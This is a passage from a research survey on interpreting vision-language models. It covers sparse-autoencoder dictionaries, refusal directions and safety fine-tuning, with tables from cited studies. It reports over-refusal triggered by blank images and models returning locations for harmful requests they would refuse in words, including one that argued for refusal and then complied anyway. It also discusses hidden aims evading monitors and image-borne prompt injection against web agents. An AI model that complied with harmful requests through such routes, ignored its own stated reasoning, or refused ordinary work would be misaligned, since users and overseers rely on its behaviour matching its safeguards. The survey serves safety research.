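The encoders' training probably explains much of the gap. CLIP learns to match whole images to whole captions, which requires little information about where anything is. DINOv2 and I-JEPA learn from images alone, DINOv2 by relating small crops to the full picture and I-JEPA by predicting missing regions. With CLIP and the smaller Gemma, the "cat" feature might fire most strongly on a patch of sofa. That would be a serious defect for someone trying to find out which part of a web page misled an agent, and LLaVA-NeXT uses CLIP as its encoder.

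The researchers then used text features to change how the model processed images. In a picture of a cat on a couch, they subtracted the text dictionary's "cat" direction from the patches showing the cat, and the model described a person on the couch instead. When they added "dog", it described a dog on the couch and still included the pillow. Applying the same change to the words of the prompt produced a description of a dog playing in the grass with a cat next to it, which suggests that editing the patches changed how the model processed them. Adding a "danger" direction to the patches showing a different dog made the model advise against approaching it.

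In a larger test on 100 photographs, a judge model gave each edit 2 points if the target changed and everything else in the description was true, 1 if the target changed but the description included other, invented details, and 0 if the edit failed. The table gives the average scores with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. VisionSAE and PatchSAE are earlier methods that steer CLIP itself, using dictionaries trained on images.

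| Method | Encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Same edits, no added loss | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Same edits, no added loss | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| VisionSAE | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Kravets and colleagues report improvements of 35 per cent in removal and 47 per cent in replacement over the best earlier method. These are gains in average score, not in the number of objects removed or replaced, and they compare systems with different encoders. When every method uses CLIP, VISTA does worse than both older methods, and the added loss makes its results slightly worse. With DINOv2, however, the added loss raised the share of edits that changed the target from almost none to almost all, though about half of the successful removals introduced invented details. This is good evidence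 that text features can control how a model interprets an image, if the encoder preserves information about where things are.

### A property of training, not of deployed models

VISTA shows that developers can train a model so that features learned from text also respond to images. It doesn't show that deployed models already have this property, and the results without the added loss suggest that some don't. An auditor who receives a finished model would have to retrain part of it to apply the method, and features that work in the retrained model may not work in the original. Kravets and colleagues also kept all their language models frozen. A developer who trains the language model on images too, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-VL, would have to keep updating the dictionary as the model changes.

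Using an interpretability tool as a training target also has a drawback. Before VISTA, low reconstruction error was evidence that image vectors resembled text. Once training rewards low error, the projector may achieve it in ways that leave the labels wrong. The matching rate and the edits are partly independent checks, and both gave good results with DINOv2. However, the researchers didn't test images that an attacker had designed to deceive the model, which pose a different challenge from sketches and clip art.

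Still, the method strengthens the case for putting language first. If a developer can make images readable with a few hundred hours of computing and an existing text dictionary, improving text dictionaries helps with images too. But the method requires the developer's cooperation, which outside researchers can't supply.

### Dictionaries trained on both

Another option is to train one dictionary on text and images together and count the features that respond to both. Rajaram and colleagues did this at five depths in LLaVA-NeXT, using 1.2 million captioned images. Human raters looked at the words and the image regions that activated each feature, described each set separately, and called the feature multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose with depth, which fits the idea that images and text merge in later layers. The sample was small, at about 250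 features and neurons in total.

A newer study, Liao, Yang and Wei's *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), seems to find the opposite. They trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had other models label the features. In the standard dictionaries, 77 per cent of interpretable features at layer 5 and 66 per cent at layer 20 had both a text meaning and an image meaning. The two meanings were consistent for only 29 to 33 per cent of those features.

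Multiplying the two figures gives a measure closer to what the human raters counted. By that measure, between 20 and 25 per cent of interpretable features in Qwen2.5-VL had consistent meanings in text and images, with no clear rise or fall across the four layers tested. Much of the conflict therefore comes from different definitions, but the studies still disagree about whether sharing increases with depth. They used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the remaining disagreement.

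Mismatched features are a worry for anyone who hopes to reuse text labels on images. One feature in Liao and colleagues' work fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Another fires on city skylines and on descriptions of Pomeranians. A researcher who named the first feature from text would report an umpire whenever it fired on a pug. If the label were "deception", the same mistake could waste a lot of time or lead people to ignore warnings that were sometimes right.

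Some of the mismatch may come from the labelling. Liao and colleagues measured how consistently a feature stands for one concept and got about 0.5 for images and 0.87 for text, so the image labels were probably less reliable. They tried to fix this by grouping neighbouring patches into regions and penalizing features that fired across several regions or on only part of one. This raised the consistency rate by 1 to 4 percentage points but reduced the number of features that served both modalities. At layer 15, the share of interpretable features with consistent meanings fell from about 22 per cent to 14.

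The choice of method can also make a model's representations of images and text look more separate than they are. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) trained dictionaries on CLIP and three other models that represent images and captions. Standard SAEs tended to learn separate features for images and text, even though the models place matching images and captions in the same region of their space. An alternative called matching pursuit picks one feature at a time, subtracts its contribution and looks for the next feature in what remains. It found many more features that responded to both images and text.

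### Text features before and after multimodal training

Most developers don't freeze the language model when they add images, so an existing text dictionary may no longer fit it. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) measured how text features change in three VLMs built on small language models that already had text dictionaries: LLaVA-MORE (LLaMA 3.1), PaliGemma 2 (Gemma 2) and InternVL3.5-2B (Qwen3). They continued training each dictionary on activations from the VLM as it answered questions about 50,000 images, then compared each feature's direction before and after.

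They trained only on the text positions, reasoning that image information appears there once the model uses it to process the text. Dictionaries trained this way reconstructed the activations best and stayed closest to the original dictionaries, while including image positions caused larger shifts in the early layers. This fits the earlier finding that image vectors are least like text when they first enter the model. The public release, OX-PIXL's *MMDiff*, provides dictionaries for all 26 layers of PaliGemma 2 and all 32 layers of LLaVA-MORE.

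The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$c_f = \frac{d_f^{\text{before}} \cdot d_f^{\text{after}}}{\lVert d_f^{\text{before}} \rVert \, \lVert d_f^{\text{after}} \rVert}.$$

A feature counted as adapted if its similarity was among the lowest 25 per cent and it fired when the model answered questions about images. About 5 per cent of features met both conditions in LLaVA-MORE, 20 per cent in PaliGemma 2 and 13 per cent in InternVL3.5. The cut-off meant that no more than 25 per cent of features could count as adapted, however much or little they had changed, so these figures do not show that at least 80 per cent of each text dictionary survived.

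A direction that has changed may still be useful. Suppose the "dog" direction in the earlier toy case was $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ before multimodal training and $(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ after it. The cosine similarity is 0.96, so if the new feature is present at strength 4, the old direction still registers 3.84, which would make little difference to a monitor. If the direction had moved to $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, the similarity would be 0.48. The old direction would then register only 1.92, and a monitor with a threshold of 2 would miss the feature.

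Removing the adapted features made the models less accurate. Batra and colleagues selected those that fired unusually often on questions about spatial relations and removed them one at a time from the text positions at every layer. Removing a PaliGemma 2 feature for "right side of" lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points on a set of questions built around that feature, with almost no effect on general questions about images. The average drop for the top features was 10 to 15 points, depending on the model.

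The same method was also tested on VLSBench, a benchmark of harmful requests whose intent is clear only from the image. In PaliGemma 2, removing the best single feature in each of six categories reduced successful attacks by 18 to 28 points. The average reduction across all 1,061 candidate features was about 10 points, and for a minority of them, removal made the model's output collapse instead of making it refuse. These results are useful for robustness but do not bear directly on whether a model hides its failures from a user.

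These results give some support to both sides of the priority debate. Some behaviour that depends on images involves features that multimodal training changed, so researchers who rely on an old text dictionary have reason to check that it still works. But the old dictionary was a very good starting point. When the team trained a dictionary for LLaVA-MORE from scratch on the same data, the ten features that looked most spatial fired on every example, and removing them changed nothing. The scratch-built dictionary might have done better with more data or a different way of choosing features, but on this evidence, updating a text dictionary is much easier than replacing it.

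### Drawings written as text

These VLMs are all small, with language models of at most 9 billion parameters. At Anthropic, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked for features that respond to both words and drawings in much more capable models, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they used drawings made of text instead of actual images. Some were ASCII art, in which typed characters form a picture. Others were in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code, for example as a yellow circle with two smaller black circles inside it.

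The researchers found a feature that fired on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles representing eyes in SVG code, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. They had removed any comments that might have identified the eyes. An @ sign activated the feature only after enough of the head had appeared for the sign to make sense as an eye.

Some features found in text also control how a model draws. The team found features for steering by looking at plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats. When they asked Sonnet 4.5's base model to draw a face in the style of a smiling one and steered against a "say smile" feature, the face frowned. At half strength, its mouth was a straight line. Features that promote a word in the output worked better for steering drawings than features that respond to the word in the input.

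These features also missed things that are obvious in the finished picture. In one human-drawn dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature fired until the researchers moved the nose's code further down the file. When they moved a different dog's mouth away from its eyes, the "mouth" feature fired most strongly on its red collar. An attacker might exploit this sensitivity to order, and a dictionary that passed its tests on ordinary drawings could still fail on a rearranged one.

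Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting. It shows that capable models can connect a word with a shape when both are given as text. The drawings never pass through a vision encoder or projector, so the work doesn't show whether the same features would fire on a photograph.

### From small models to frontier systems

Small open models are good for finding out what can happen and for catching mistakes in a method. Experiments on them have shown that a text dictionary can fail on images at every layer, that developers can train it to succeed, and that a feature can mean different things in words and pictures. These experiments don't establish how often any of this happens in a frontier system, and the results already vary a great deal among small models. CLIP's localization score more than tripled from the smaller Gemma to the larger one,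 then fell most of the way back with a LLaMA about the size of the larger Gemma. Testing only the two Gemmas might have suggested that scale was solving the problem.

Extrapolating to models trained on several modalities from the start is even harder. Text tools might work better on these models in one respect. The delay that Venhoff and colleagues found may occur because the projector feeds images into a language model trained only on text. A model trained on both together might have developed shared features in its first layers.

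But training on both text and images doesn't force a model to use the same directions for both. It may develop features that fire almost entirely on images, and a dictionary trained on text would be unlikely to learn them. Such a model also has no text-only predecessor, so researchers couldn't make the before-and-after comparison that Batra and colleagues made. I don't think the small models give much reason to favour either possibility.

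Gemma 3's language model was trained on images, and Gemma Scope 2 already provides text dictionaries for every layer, so researchers could repeat Venhoff and colleagues' three measurements on it without training anything new. If they had a text dictionary for the encoder-free version of Gemma 4, they could do the same on a model closer to natively multimodal models. Only the laboratories that own closed models can run the test on them, and they could do so without publishing the weights.

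The most informative version would test a feature that someone might use as an alarm, and would measure the feature at the text positions. For example, researchers could give an agent 1,000 web pages with malicious instructions typed into the text, then the same pages with the instructions inside an image, and count how often a feature for malicious instructions fires before the agent acts. If it fired on 90 per cent of the typed instructions and 60 per cent of the pictured ones, text tools would miss 40 per cent of the pictured attacks. That would put $m$ at 0.4 for such attacks, between the sceptic's 0.2 and the advocate's 0.7. A quarter of those misses would reflect a weakness that the dictionary also has with text, since the feature would miss 10 per cent of the typed instructions too.

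## Whether safety training carries over to images

A model can recognise something in an image without responding as it would to the same thing in text. Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests mainly with written examples, because unsafe images with suitable responses are harder to collect. A vision-language model (VLM) therefore gets most of its tendency to refuse from the language model inside it. Even where a feature responds to both words and pictures, the model may have learned to refuse only when words activate that feature.

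In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what triggers refusal in ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They combined harmful, harmless and neutral requests with eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image and a harmful one. The request affected refusal much more than the image did. Five of the models refused openly harmful requests more than 90 per cent of the time, whatever the image.

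The neutral request asked for the steps of whatever activity the image showed, so any harm had to come from the image. With harmful images, refusal rates ranged from 10 per cent for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, so some models clearly do respond to harmful content in images. Li and colleagues chose topics that models reliably refuse in text, so their results may not hold for borderline cases. An image can also make a model less likely to refuse a request that it would turn down in text alone.

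### The refusal direction

Researchers often study these failures with the refusal direction, which separates a model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. Work on text models by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 found that a single direction of this kind largely controls refusal. To compute it, a researcher records the residual stream at the last position of each prompt, just before the model starts its answer, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one:

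$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This takes two sets of prompts and no dictionary. Each layer has its own direction. The position of a new activation $h$ along it is

$$p(h) = \frac{(h - \mu_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

which is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average.

Suppose activations had three numbers, with a harmless average of $(1,\ 2,\ 0)$ and a harmful average of $(4,\ 6,\ 0)$. Then $r = (3,\ 4,\ 0)$, and its squared length is 25. A request with the activation $(2.5,\ 3,\ 5)$ has the position

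$$p = \frac{1.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 + 5 \times 0}{25} = 0.34,$$

about a third of the way to the harmful average. The third number is the largest in the activation, but it has no effect on the result. The measure ignores everything that doesn't lie along $r$.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents harmfulness, upcoming refusal, or both, since a model's activations could differ between the two sets for either reason. Some researchers reduce the ambiguity by keeping only the harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, but the two sets still differ in both harmfulness and refusal.

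### A text direction applied to images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from text alone could make VLMs refuse harmful images. They asked five models to caption safe and unsafe pictures. Without intervention, the models refused between 0.2 and 22.9 per cent of the unsafe ones.

In a preliminary test on three of the models, steering along the text direction raised refusal more for unsafe images than for safe ones at most layers, so the direction partly carried over. But steering also made models refuse harmless images, because images already lay toward refusal, whatever they showed. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4 per cent of harmless images.

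D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what all images have in common and subtracting it. They gave each model randomly coloured images, which it processes as pictures but which have no meaningful content, and averaged the activations. In the toy case, suppose this average were $(2.8,\ 4.4,\ 5)$, at position 0.6. A safe photograph at 0.5 and an unsafe one at 0.8 would both seem fairly harmful. Subtracting 0.6 moves them to −0.1 and 0.2, so the sign now separates them.

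The MARS method steers toward refusal only when the centred value is positive. It uses one layer, chosen with text data, and sets the size of the push to the distance from the nearer of the two text averages. That size doesn't shrink as the centred value approaches zero, so a safe image with a value just above zero still gets a full push.

The table shows percentages before and after the intervention. MMMU is a test of questions about images from many academic subjects.

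| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

These are large gains for a method that uses no harmful images. Some models needed centring; without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2 per cent of safe pictures and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9 per cent. The same text directions also raised refusal on video, from 28.8 to 88.2 per cent in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7 to 11.9 per cent in InternVL3.5.

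Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe pictures in the captioning test, but it lost a quarter of its accuracy on MMMU, which D'Incà and colleagues attribute to "modest over-refusal". A developer who checked only the captions would have thought the method had almost no side effects. The refusal rates are also somewhat crude, because the researchers counted a response as a refusal if it matched any of a list of stock phrases.

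### One direction or fifty

Li and colleagues conclude that safety on images does not have a simple structure, despite how much one text direction can do. They looked for individual neurons that refusal depends on and found between 48 and 130 per model for harmful text. For harmful images they found at most nine, and none in two models. The few image neurons they found had no consistent effect on images from other sources.

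They also measured how much refusal depends on the directions that best separate harmful inputs from safe ones, using more and more directions at a time. The effect levelled off at about five directions for text but kept growing up to 50 for images, so they describe visual safety as diffuse.

Li and colleagues report their results for Qwen2.5-VL in the most detail, and these support a weaker conclusion. The effect on images grew from 33 percentage points with five directions to 53 with 50, but the effect of random directions grew too. With the random effect subtracted, the figures are 22 points for five directions and 28 for 50, and the single best direction already accounts for 25. For text, the five directions accounted for only 5 points before any subtraction, so it is hard to say that they contain most of what makes the model refuse. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't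 separate the dimensions of visual safety from those of vision in general.

A signal can be spread over thousands of neurons and still lie mostly along one direction, which is a good reason to study directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder finds directions, but subtracting one average activation from another also gives a direction and takes much less compute.

### Answers in the form of a location

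Safety training can also fail to carry over when the form of the answer changes. Many VLMs can return a point or a box on an image, a task known as visual grounding, and software or a robot may then act on that location. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same image and question, but one called for an answer in words and the other for a location. In one pair, the question was which people in a photograph use drugs. A model explained in words that the image contained no evidence of this, but returned a box when asked for a location.

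All five models refused less often when the answer was a location than when it was in words. The average refusal rate fell from 62.9 to 19.4 per cent on requests involving direct harm, from 75.9 to 16.7 per cent on questions that invited social stereotypes, and from 43.8 to 12.7 per cent on requests that would have a robot endanger people or property. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but even it refused only 39.6 per cent of the robot requests in location form, compared with 86.0 per cent in words.

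The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models to refuse harmful location requests and measured where such requests fell on the refusal axis. On this axis, 0 is the average of harmless text prompts and 1 is the average of harmful ones. The positions below are averages over the middle and upper layers, for the version of fine-tuning that taught models to refuse in plain language.

| | VisionReasoner, before | VisionReasoner, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
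|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of harmful requests | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Position of benign requests | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Refusal, direct harm (%) | 3.9 | 97.4 | 9.7 | 96.5 |
| Refusal, social bias (%) | 0.6 | 95.8 | 15.0 | 92.8 |
| Refusal, robot safety (%) | 3.0 | 85.4 | 4.9 | 68.9 |

Before fine-tuning, VisionReasoner's activations on harmful location requests looked almost like those on harmless text. Afterwards they were about halfway along the axis, while activations on benign requests moved much less. This fits the change in behaviour but doesn't prove that the movement caused the refusals.

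A request's position on the axis also does not directly give its chance of refusal. Harmful requests to VisionReasoner had an average position of 0.49, and it refused most of them. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL's benign requests averaged 0.25, slightly higher than its harmful ones had before. A monitor that flagged requests above 0.2 would flag the average benign request to the fine-tuned model. Anyone using the axis as a monitor would have to recalibrate it after each round of training.

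VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning, which gives some idea of whether it recognised the harm. On the questions about stereotypes, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5 per cent of the time, yet it returned a location in more than 99 per cent of cases, so it often recognised a problem without acting on it. Its reasoning supported refusal only 12.5 per cent of the time on direct harm and 3 per cent on robot safety, so failure to recognise the harm may explain more of the gap in those two categories.

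Both versions of each request included the image, so the study doesn't compare image inputs with text inputs. The failure occurred between understanding the request and producing an answer. Shayegani and colleagues fixed it by changing only the language model, keeping the vision encoder and projector frozen. A dictionary for the encoder would probably have helped little here.

### Refusal and irrelevant images

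An irrelevant image can change what a model refuses. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank picture to a series of written requests. They concentrated on borderline requests, meaning harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as privacy or self-harm. On these, adding the picture raised the refusal rate from 12 to 63 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12 to 46 for GPT-4o mini, and from 11 to 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but changed it little for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On plainly neutral instructions, the rate moved by no more than 2 percentage points for three of the four models.

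There is a reasonable case for some extra caution when a request includes an image. People may attach pictures more often when a subject is risky, and the blank image reduced harmful answers on a matched set of harmful requests by 5 to 18 points in the three affected models. But this caution shouldn't depend on the picture's colour, and Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one. In the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing a small blank image with a large one raised the refusal rate by 16 points, whereas extra text of the same length had no such effect.

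Telling the models to ignore the picture removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase. A system message that mentioned an attached image raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate from 14 to 39 per cent, even though no image was attached.

This resembles what D'Incà and colleagues found inside models, where even coloured rectangles shifted activations toward refusal. But the two results don't match neatly. The internal shift was strongest in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, while in Zhang and colleagues' tests refusals changed by only 7 points in the 12-billion-parameter version and by about 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Differences in size and prompts may explain this, or the cause may be something the text-derived direction doesn't capture. Decomposition might help, since comparing the features that a black and a white image activate could suggest why a model treats them differently. Subtracting the average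 activation of blank images would be an easier first experiment.

### Whether simpler repairs are enough

Advocates of decomposition can cite these failures as evidence that safety training on text doesn't reliably extend to images. But developers may be able to fix the failures without decomposing the models. If so, the failures show a need for better safety training and give researchers little reason to build dictionaries.

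Fine-tuning has worked best so far. Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned two models, each on only 120 to 300 examples of refusal mixed with a few thousand benign and ordinary location tasks. They compared the results with two system prompts. One told the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the other also gave it placeholder coordinates to return. Neither prompt brought average refusal of harmful location requests above 21 per cent in these models, while fine-tuning raised it by 76 to 90 percentage points. In Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning also caused less over-refusal across several benign tests, at about 7 per cent compared with 7.7 and 19.4 per cent for the prompts.

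The training examples had to include locations. When the researchers removed every safety example that involved a location, refusal of harmful location requests fell to between 0 and 3 per cent, below where it had started, although refusal in words rose in two of the three areas. That version had only 20 examples of refusal, but they were enough to change its answers in words. Training on location examples alone improved refusal in both forms, but it raised refusals on a separate set of harmless requests from 15.3 to 55.0 per cent. So fine-tuning can close a gap with little effort once somebody has found it, but it shouldn't be expected to close gaps nobody has looked for.

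More elaborate training doesn't necessarily work better. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) studied cases in which an image and a request are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as a picture of a fire and a question about the warmest place to put cold hands. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,400 examples and compared it with a version that other researchers had aligned through a much more elaborate process involving reinforcement learning. The simpler version gave safe answers 69.5 per cent of the time and refused 7.0 per cent of benign requests, compared with 61.1 and 42.3 per cent for the other version. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler version, because they designed its training data specifically for this kind of harm.

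They argue that such scores can't distinguish a lasting change from a superficial one, so they don't present this as a success for light fine-tuning and say an audit has to look inside the model as well. They also found that recognising harm and refusing it can occur separately inside these models. This matters for simple probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. A probe that detects harm very accurately may be enough to trigger a warning, but the direction it finds may not control the model's behaviour.

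D'Incà and colleagues compared MARS with a trained classifier of this sort, which replaces the model's answer with a refusal when it detects danger. With the classifier, Gemma 3 refused 90.0 per cent of unsafe images, more than twice as many as with MARS, but also 71.1 per cent of safe ones. Qwen3-VL refused only 20.1 per cent of unsafe images with the classifier, compared with 78.5 per cent with MARS. Asking models to check their own answers helped substantially only on Molmo2. An earlier text-based steering method raised refusal rates by less than 5 percentage points on every model, so a direction taken from text is not enough by itself.

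None of these comparisons includes a sparse autoencoder. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Dr. No*, but for a different kind of refusal: declining to answer a question when the image or the options don't support an answer. They used the sparse autoencoders that Rajaram and colleagues published for LLaVA-NeXT, and steered with the three features most associated with declining and the three most associated with answering. They compared this with dense steering, which uses raw activations without an autoencoder, and with adding a fixed bonus to the score of the option "Unanswerable".

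The first column of results balances accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. The other columns give the percentage of matched pairs in which the model answered the solvable question correctly and declined the unsolvable one.

| Method | General test | Correct option missing | Options don't fit question | Question doesn't fit image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
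| Prompt to decline when unsure | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Best of six confidence measures | 37.3 | 41.3 | 49.4 | 54.9 |
| Fixed bonus to "Unanswerable" | 36.3 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Dense steering | 38.2 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Steering with SAE features | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

The dictionary beat dense steering on all four tests, by 0.5 to 5.5 points, which is modest evidence in favour of decomposition. On two of the tests, though, a simple instruction or a confidence threshold did better than either kind of steering. The features' labels did not contribute to the gains, because Hasanov and colleagues chose features by how well they separated the two kinds of example.

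Similar evidence comes from text-only models. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) reports that steering with a modified SAE shifted 0.34 of the probability for an answer's first word onto refusal words, compared with 0.11 for a simpler method based on the average of safe prompts. The margin is wide, but the simpler method is only one of several a developer might use, and neither figure shows what would happen with images.

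The reply is therefore mostly right about refusal. Developers can make large improvements with a few hundred well-chosen examples or a centred text direction, and a dictionary has so far added at most a few points on images.

### Misuse and a model's own aims

Most of this evidence concerns misuse. D'Incà, Li and Shayegani, each with colleagues, tested whether a model helps a person who asks for something harmful or prejudiced. Lee and colleagues' example of cold hands and a fire is closer to an accident, Zhang and colleagues mainly measured unnecessary refusals, and Hasanov and colleagues studied overconfidence. These problems all matter to users, but none of the studies tests whether a model pursues aims of its own or hides them.

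Poor training is enough to explain why VisionReasoner argues for refusal and then complies. A model that conceals its aims would leave its objectionable reasons out of the text, whereas VisionReasoner wrote down its objection to the request and complied anyway. The behavior does show that a monitor can't assume a model's action will follow its written reasoning.

The closest result comes from Gulati and Raval (2026), as summarised by Zhang and colleagues. They fine-tuned an aligned VLM on a narrow task and found that its safety behaviour changed sharply, well beyond that task. Tests with images revealed substantially more damage than text-only tests of the same model, so a developer who tested only with text would have underestimated it. The result is more relevant to alignment than attacks by hostile users because the change came from training, but it isn't evidence that the model acquired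 a goal.

Simple repairs that work for refusal may not work for hidden aims, because they depend on labelled examples. A researcher can easily collect requests that a model refused and requests that it answered, then average the activations or train on the responses. Cases where a model concealed something for reasons of its own are much harder to collect, since successful concealment would be labelled as honest. Researchers can instruct a model to deceive, but the resulting activation direction might represent following that instruction. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without such labels, so it could in principle reveal something that nobody had thought to test for.

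This is the best argument for full decomposition that is consistent with the evidence on refusal, and it applies to text as much as to images. Hasanov and colleagues did not test it, because they used labelled examples to choose their features. The failure on location requests would be a good test case. One team could receive a dictionary for a model that still has the failure, and another could receive only ordinary tests and probes, with neither team told about the failure. If the first team found it sooner, that would be much better evidence for decomposition than a few extra points of steering accuracy.

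## Encoders, video models and robots: systems without language at their centre

Researchers who study a VLM can at least start from a text dictionary, because every VLM contains a language model. They can't do this with a standalone vision encoder or a video model that learned only to fill in missing parts of a scene. On the measure used in the earlier estimate, text tools miss nearly everything inside these systems. How much that matters for alignment is a separate question. Robots fall in between, because many of their controllers contain a language model but produce movements instead of sentences.

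### What changes without words

Two of the difficulties that Joseph and Nanda described, attention in both directions and the lack of a fixed vocabulary, apply fully to these networks. A patch is also a less natural unit than a word, since it may contain half an ear and part of a fence. Many vision transformers also have an extra position, the CLS token, which summarises the whole image. Joseph and colleagues found that, in CLIP, the CLS token used more of a dictionary's features in deeper layers while the patches used fewer, so settings that suit one may not suit the other.

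CLIP's training on captions gives it a partial substitute for a vocabulary. A researcher can pass a list of words through CLIP's text encoder and see which comes out closest to the image, though the answer depends on the list. DINO and Meta's V-JEPA learned from images or video alone and have no such substitute. Researchers have to label these models' features by looking at the pictures that activate them, or by comparing the features with something measurable, such as the speed of a ball.

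### Dictionaries for CLIP

Prisma, a library Joseph introduced in 2024, makes this research easier to start. By 2025 it included more than 80 trained SAEs and a single interface to more than 75 image and video transformers. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of the base versions of CLIP and DINO, each expanding 768 numbers into 49,152 features. Prisma also includes circuit-tracing tools and tiny vision transformers, with one to four layers, for trying out ideas. It keeps the naming conventions of TransformerLens, a library for language models, so researchers can switch easily between the two.

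The dictionaries had hundreds of active features per patch, and when the team limited them to 64 or 128 per position, some features still mixed unrelated things. In some layers, replacing CLIP's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction made CLIP better at its task. The team suggests that the dictionary may remove noise. This improvement complicates auditing, because a reconstruction that outperforms the original activations isn't a faithful copy of them.

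A companion study measured how precisely such features control CLIP's output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set one feature at a time to a very high value in every patch and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. They scored each feature by the squares of these changes. If a feature moves all the probability onto $n$ words in equal shares, its score is

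$$S = n \times \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n},$$

so 1 means a single word and 0.1 means about ten. Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 were close to perfect. One moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". The "apache" feature spread it over words to do with helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

Of the other 89 per cent of features, some may have no effect on the output, some may work only in combination, and some may stand for things that none of the 5,000 words describes. The score also does not measure whether the words are related, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two kinds of tree.

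A quarter of the features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the layer's 768 raw coordinates reached about 50. But that quarter contained only 192 coordinates, so they reached one word for every four tested, compared with one for every 22 features. The dictionary's advantage is that it supplies many more directions to try, though a typical one works no better than a raw coordinate.

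The most practical test used typographic attacks, in which writing a word such as "tiger" on a picture makes CLIP classify the picture as a tiger. The team added words to ordinary photographs, found the features that became more active, and removed 495 of them. They compared this with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token before each class name. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that CLIP classified correctly in RTA-100, PAINT, and a collection by Materzyńska and colleagues.

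| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE features removed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 percentage points. Used alone, this method beat the older defence only on PAINT, by one point, but the two methods together did well. The dictionary thus gave a useful gain in robustness, which the work on refusal has yet to match.

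Results on misleading correlations were weaker. In photographs of celebrities, removing features for blond hair raised CLIP's accuracy at recognising gender from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent for the group on which it was least accurate. With birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, removing background features raised the worst group's accuracy only from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent. When the team accepted losses of up to 4 per cent for other groups, accuracy for the worst group reached 86.7 per cent on the celebrity photographs and 36.6 per cent on the birds. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering with SAEs also improved a larger CLIP model's accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than it improved a small model's.

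### Physics inside video models

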